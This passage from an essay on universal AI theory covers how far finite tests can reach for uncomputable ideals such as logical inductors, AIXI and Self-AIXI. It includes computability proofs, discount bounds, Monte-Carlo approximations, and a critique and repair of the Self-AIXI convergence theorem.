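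The stricter definition excludes many markets that the original one admits. If a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents for long enough, the share-a-day trader's profits push the supertrader over the limit, even if the market's prices are perfect afterwards. This is what a critic of the trillion days wanted, but the protection is weak. Under the weights, trader k with budget b can never earn more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, which is about 6.3 million dollars for a trader in twentieth place with a budget of one dollar. If this trader buys a share a day, the limit guarantees only that the market won't price a proved theorem at 50 cents for more than about 12.6 million days.

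The result also depends on the order of the list. Moving the share-a-day trader from twentieth place to first would cut the 12.6 million days to 24. The idea of good reasoning doesn't determine which trader should come first, so two researchers with different lists could disagree about whether the same market passes. The original criterion avoids this problem because it treats every efficient trader alike and places no limit on how much any of them may earn before the market learns.

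## What finite tests reach in an uncomputable ideal

A logical inductor is a program that can be run, but no finite run shows whether it meets the definition, which depends only on behavior in the limit. No program can compute AIXI, yet if later rewards count for less, its first few hundred steps determine almost all of its value. Dependence on the limit and uncomputability are therefore separate obstacles, and a test that fails because of one may work despite the other.

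### Why no program can compute AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program computes AIXI's actions, whichever universal Turing machine supplies the prior. Suppose that a program did:

1. Let μ be an environment that runs this program to predict the agent's next action. It pays 0 for as long as the predictions are right, and 1 at every step from the first wrong prediction onwards.
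2. μ is computable, so it has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture.
3. In μ, AIXI always acts as predicted and earns nothing. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so the value it expects from carrying on tends to 0.
4. AIXI never gives μ a probability below w, because μ has predicted every reward correctly. Doing something unexpected is therefore always worth at least w, and at some point this is more than carrying on is worth. AIXI must then do something unexpected, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

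If the agent lives for a fixed number of steps, a program can store a finite table of everything AIXI would do, but no program can produce the right table for every lifetime. The main obstacle is the mixture over all programs rather than planning. If the agent knows which computable environment it is in, and that environment never stops responding, a program can find a policy as close to optimal as desired.

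### An agent that a program can approach

Some uncomputable things are still *limit computable*, meaning a program can keep revising its answer and get as close as one likes to the right one, though nobody can tell when it has. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes this as the highest level an ordinary computer can approach. Leike and Hutter think any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research.

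Two problems make the ideal agent harder to compute. The first is ties, because establishing that two actions have exactly equal value is harder than finding the better one when they differ. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best avoids this problem. The second is a fault in Hutter's definition for agents with an unlimited future. It counted rewards only in histories that go on forever, so it ignored rewards from programs in the mixture that later stop responding.

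Leike and Hutter show the fault with a choice between two actions. The first earns a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second earns 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no more reward. The old definition recommends the second action, which is a counterexample to the claim that it describes an agent that maximises expected reward. Checking this takes one line of arithmetic and doesn't require computing AIXI's mixture, because the definition already goes wrong for an agent that knows its environment.

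When the definition counts every reward received, an agent within ε of AIXI is limit computable on every universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove that under the old definition, even an agent within ε of AIXI is not limit computable on some universal machines. They state in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, but the only negative result they prove for every machine is that AIXI is not computable. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike adds a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal, which AIXI is not.

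Limit computability raises the same problem as logical inductors, though. A program that approaches AIXI may recommend one action for a billion steps of computation and then switch to another, and its output doesn't show whether it will switch again.

### What 459 steps can settle

Suppose that each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. After k steps, the share of the total weight still to come is 0.99ᵏ. Two policies that choose the same actions for the first k steps have the same expected rewards during those steps. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policies' values can't differ by more than the remaining share:

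|V(π₁, ν) − V(π₂, ν)| ≤ 0.99ᵏ.

This share is 0.01002 after 458 steps and 0.00992 after 459, so 459 steps determine a policy's value to within 0.01. The bound holds in every environment, so it also holds for the average over all environments, which is Legg–Hutter intelligence.

Some claims about value can therefore be checked with a finite test. If a discounting agent earns nothing in its first 459 steps in an environment without randomness, its value there is below 0.01, whatever it earns later. By contrast, a logical inductor can still recover after a trillion bad days.

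The number depends on the discount. With 0.999 in place of 0.99, it rises to 4,603. If step t has the weight 1/(t(t + 1)), then 99 steps are enough at the start, but an agent at step 1,000 has to look at the next 99,000. Discounting also doesn't make the asymptotic kinds of optimality testable. They concern the value an agent can expect from step t onwards as t grows without limit, so 459 steps from any one starting point can't determine whether an agent is optimal in these senses.

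### The cost of looking that far ahead

Even with two actions and two possible *percepts* (combinations of an observation and a reward), each step can go four ways, so there are 4⁴⁵⁹, or about 10²⁷⁶, histories of 459 steps. To calculate the exact value of its first action, AIXI would have to weigh all of them, and the weights come from an uncomputable mixture.

One can only approximate the mixture by running more and more programs for longer and longer. As this continues, the total weight of the programs found to match a given history never falls. But AIXI predicts a reward by dividing the weight of the programs that match the history and then output that reward by the weight of all the programs that match the history, and this ratio can rise or fall. It might start at 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, fall to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when another program is found to match the history, and rise to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 when that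 program outputs the reward.

A tester can still bound the intelligence score of a policy that a program can run. Suppose that programs with half the total weight have given the policy a reward of 1 at each of the first 459 steps, programs with 30% of the weight have given 0 each time, and the remaining 20% have produced no output. The score is then at least 0.495, because the first group has already contributed that much. It is at most 0.703, even if every program in the last group gives the full reward. These bounds refute a claim that the policy scores 0.8, but not a claim that it scores 0.6. More computing narrows the range until the only uncertainty left comes from programs that never produce output. No general method can identify those programs, so running them may never resolve that uncertainty, although a proof about a particular program might.

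### Tables that score almost as well as AIXI

A policy that follows a finite table can score close to either the minimum or the maximum on the intelligence measure. If an agent copies AIXI's actions from a table for 459 steps and then does nothing, its score is within 0.01 of AIXI's, by the discounting bound. In their paper on bad priors, Leike and Hutter prove more generally that for any policy, computable or not, and any margin, some computable policy scores within that margin of it.

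Computable agents can therefore also score high on the intelligence measure. But the proof doesn't show how to fill in the table. With two percepts, the table needs about 10¹³⁸ entries even if it leaves out the histories that AIXI's own choices rule out, and no general method can compute the entries for tables of every length. There is also no general way to check whether a given table is right.

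### Testing an approximation

Researchers who want to watch something like AIXI have to build a substitute. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, replace both its planning and its learning. AIXI plans by examining every possible future up to its horizon. With two actions and two percepts, 12 steps give 4¹², or about 17 million, possible futures. The substitute samples only some of them, mostly the promising ones. It also replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with a mixture over *suffix trees*, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. The mixture includes every such tree up to a fixed depth and gives less weight to larger trees (*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, 2010).

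Veness and colleagues report encouraging results on various tasks with randomness and hidden information. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, later ran the same design on three small tasks: rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always repeats rock after winning with it, a poker game with three cards, and a search for a goal on a four-by-four grid. They compared it with an approximation of their own agent, AIQI, which predicts its future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment and planning. Over eight runs of each task, the AIQI program did better for the computing time it used.

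This is not evidence that AIXI is bad at rock-paper-scissors. Kim and Lee allowed the AIXI substitute 200 sampled futures per decision, and only 40 on the grid, to keep the running time manageable. They note that it can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. A failure can also come from the suffix trees. The trees Kim and Lee used for the grid cover only the last 96 bits. If an agent sees a password once and needs it a thousand steps later, a tree of that depth can't connect the two events, but some programs in AIXI's mixture can.

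A substitute's success is no easier to interpret, because it may come from something the ideal lacks. In Kim and Lee's runs, the AIXI substitute began by choosing at least 99% of its actions at random, and chose fewer at random over time. AIXI never explores in this way, and too little exploration makes it vulnerable to a dogmatic prior.

Ranking ideal agents by how well their approximations perform can mislead, as an experiment in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) illustrates. The paper proposes Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own behaviour and uses these predictions in place of a full plan. An approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. But if both ideals use the same prior, Self-AIXI can't do better than AIXI on average, because AIXI has the highest average value by definition.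 The experiment compares two ways of using limited computing power, which is useful to people building agents.

Small exact models avoid some of these difficulties. A computer can calculate exactly what a Bayesian agent will do if the agent considers only a handful of environments, and such a model can show how a failure works. Two hypotheses are enough to reproduce the effect of a dogmatic prior, but Leike and Hutter needed a proof to show that AIXI itself can have one.

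### When a failure carries over to the ideal

To infer AIXI's failure from a computable substitute's, a critic needs a theorem that bounds the difference between their values after a known amount of computation. The substitute's shortfall must also exceed that bound. For example, if the substitute's value is provably within 0.01 of AIXI's and falls 0.3 short of a performance standard, then AIXI falls at least 0.29 short. A theorem that the substitute eventually converges to AIXI is not enough, because the test may have stopped before their values were close.

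No program can supply such a guarantee for AIXI at every level of accuracy. The argument extends Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is uncomputable. Suppose a program could find, for any n, a policy whose value is always within 2⁻ⁿ of the best under AIXI's mixture. An environment could run the program and reward only departures from this policy, as μ did. Describing n takes few bits, so the weight of this environment shrinks no faster than about 1/n². For large n this is far more than 2⁻ⁿ, so the policy would fall short of the best value by more than the program allows. A useful guarantee must therefore cover a narrower class of environments or stop at some level of accuracy.

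For prediction alone, Veness and colleagues give a theorem that helps show whether a failure is due to AIXI or its substitute. If a K-bit program generates the environment, the total expected squared error of AIXI's predictions over all time is at most K × ln 2. A tester who wrote the environment as a 1,000-bit program for AIXI's machine therefore knows that this total is at most 693. If the substitute's expected total exceeds 693, AIXI would have predicted better, so the failure is due to the substitute. Veness and colleagues also prove a similar bound for mixtures over smaller classes, and note that if a mixture keeps predicting badly, its class contains no good model.

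The theorem limits how much prediction error AIXI makes but not when the errors occur, so AIXI could still make one at step one million. It also does not establish whether AIXI acts well, because a dogmatic prior can lead to poor actions without harming its predictions.

### A fault that a reader found in a proof

The main theorem about Self-AIXI shows how experiments can miss an error. Self-AIXI estimates the value of each available action, assuming it will afterwards behave as it predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Catt and colleagues set out to prove that its expected value approaches AIXI's. Their proof assumes that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that the gap between its value and the best possible value wouldn't be much larger after actions it doesn't take than it is on its actual path. They conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases.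 Their main theorem omits this assumption, although its proof relies on an earlier theorem that includes it.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion". Wyeth's example, suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, is an agent that wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but it isn't sure that it would choose to swim once it was in the water. Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks it is 60% likely to let itself sink, jumping in has an expected value of only 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would instead plan the jump and the swim together.

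The five experimental comparisons did not reveal this gap, and favorable results in more comparisons would not have closed it. A computer proof checker would have caught the missing assumption in the main theorem. But it would have accepted an assumption that nearly contains the conclusion, so a person still had to examine what the assumption meant.

Wyeth also noticed that Catt and colleagues require Self-AIXI to be among the policies it considers possible for itself, but give no example where it is. Wyeth suggested meeting this requirement with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. Wyeth's replacement for the convergence theorem assumed that the agent is nearly certain it will keep choosing the same way. A later note on the essay marks this replacement as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value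 of actions it doesn't take.

Kim and Lee repair the original result by making Self-AIXI choose at random with a small probability τ at every step. If there are A actions, each then has a probability of at least τ/A, so the agent on the island will sometimes jump and learn what it does in the water. Any particular sequence of L actions has a probability of at least (τ/A)ᴸ. Predictions that become accurate along the agent's own path must therefore also become accurate for every departure of up to L steps. Rewards after that matter little because they are discounted. Kim and Lee conclude that the agent eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best possible value, without the assumption that Wyeth criticised.

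The guarantee doesn't specify when it takes effect. The settings in Kim and Lee's main theorem, which is about AIQI but whose proof they reuse for Self-AIXI, show how weak it is in practice. With two actions, a discount of 0.99 and a margin of 0.1, the agent may explore at most once in 10,000 steps on average, and the proof has to cover departures of at least 390 steps. A particular departure of that length may have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁶⁷⁷. The guarantee therefore takes effect only once the prediction error on the agent's own path is even smaller, and no experiment could run long enough to check that.

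The repaired theorem still requires the agent to have a correct description of itself among its hypotheses, and the known way to arrange this uses a reflective oracle. An agent that explores at random forever will also sometimes jump into water where it can't swim, so the guarantee doesn't remove Leike and Hutter's doubt about traps.
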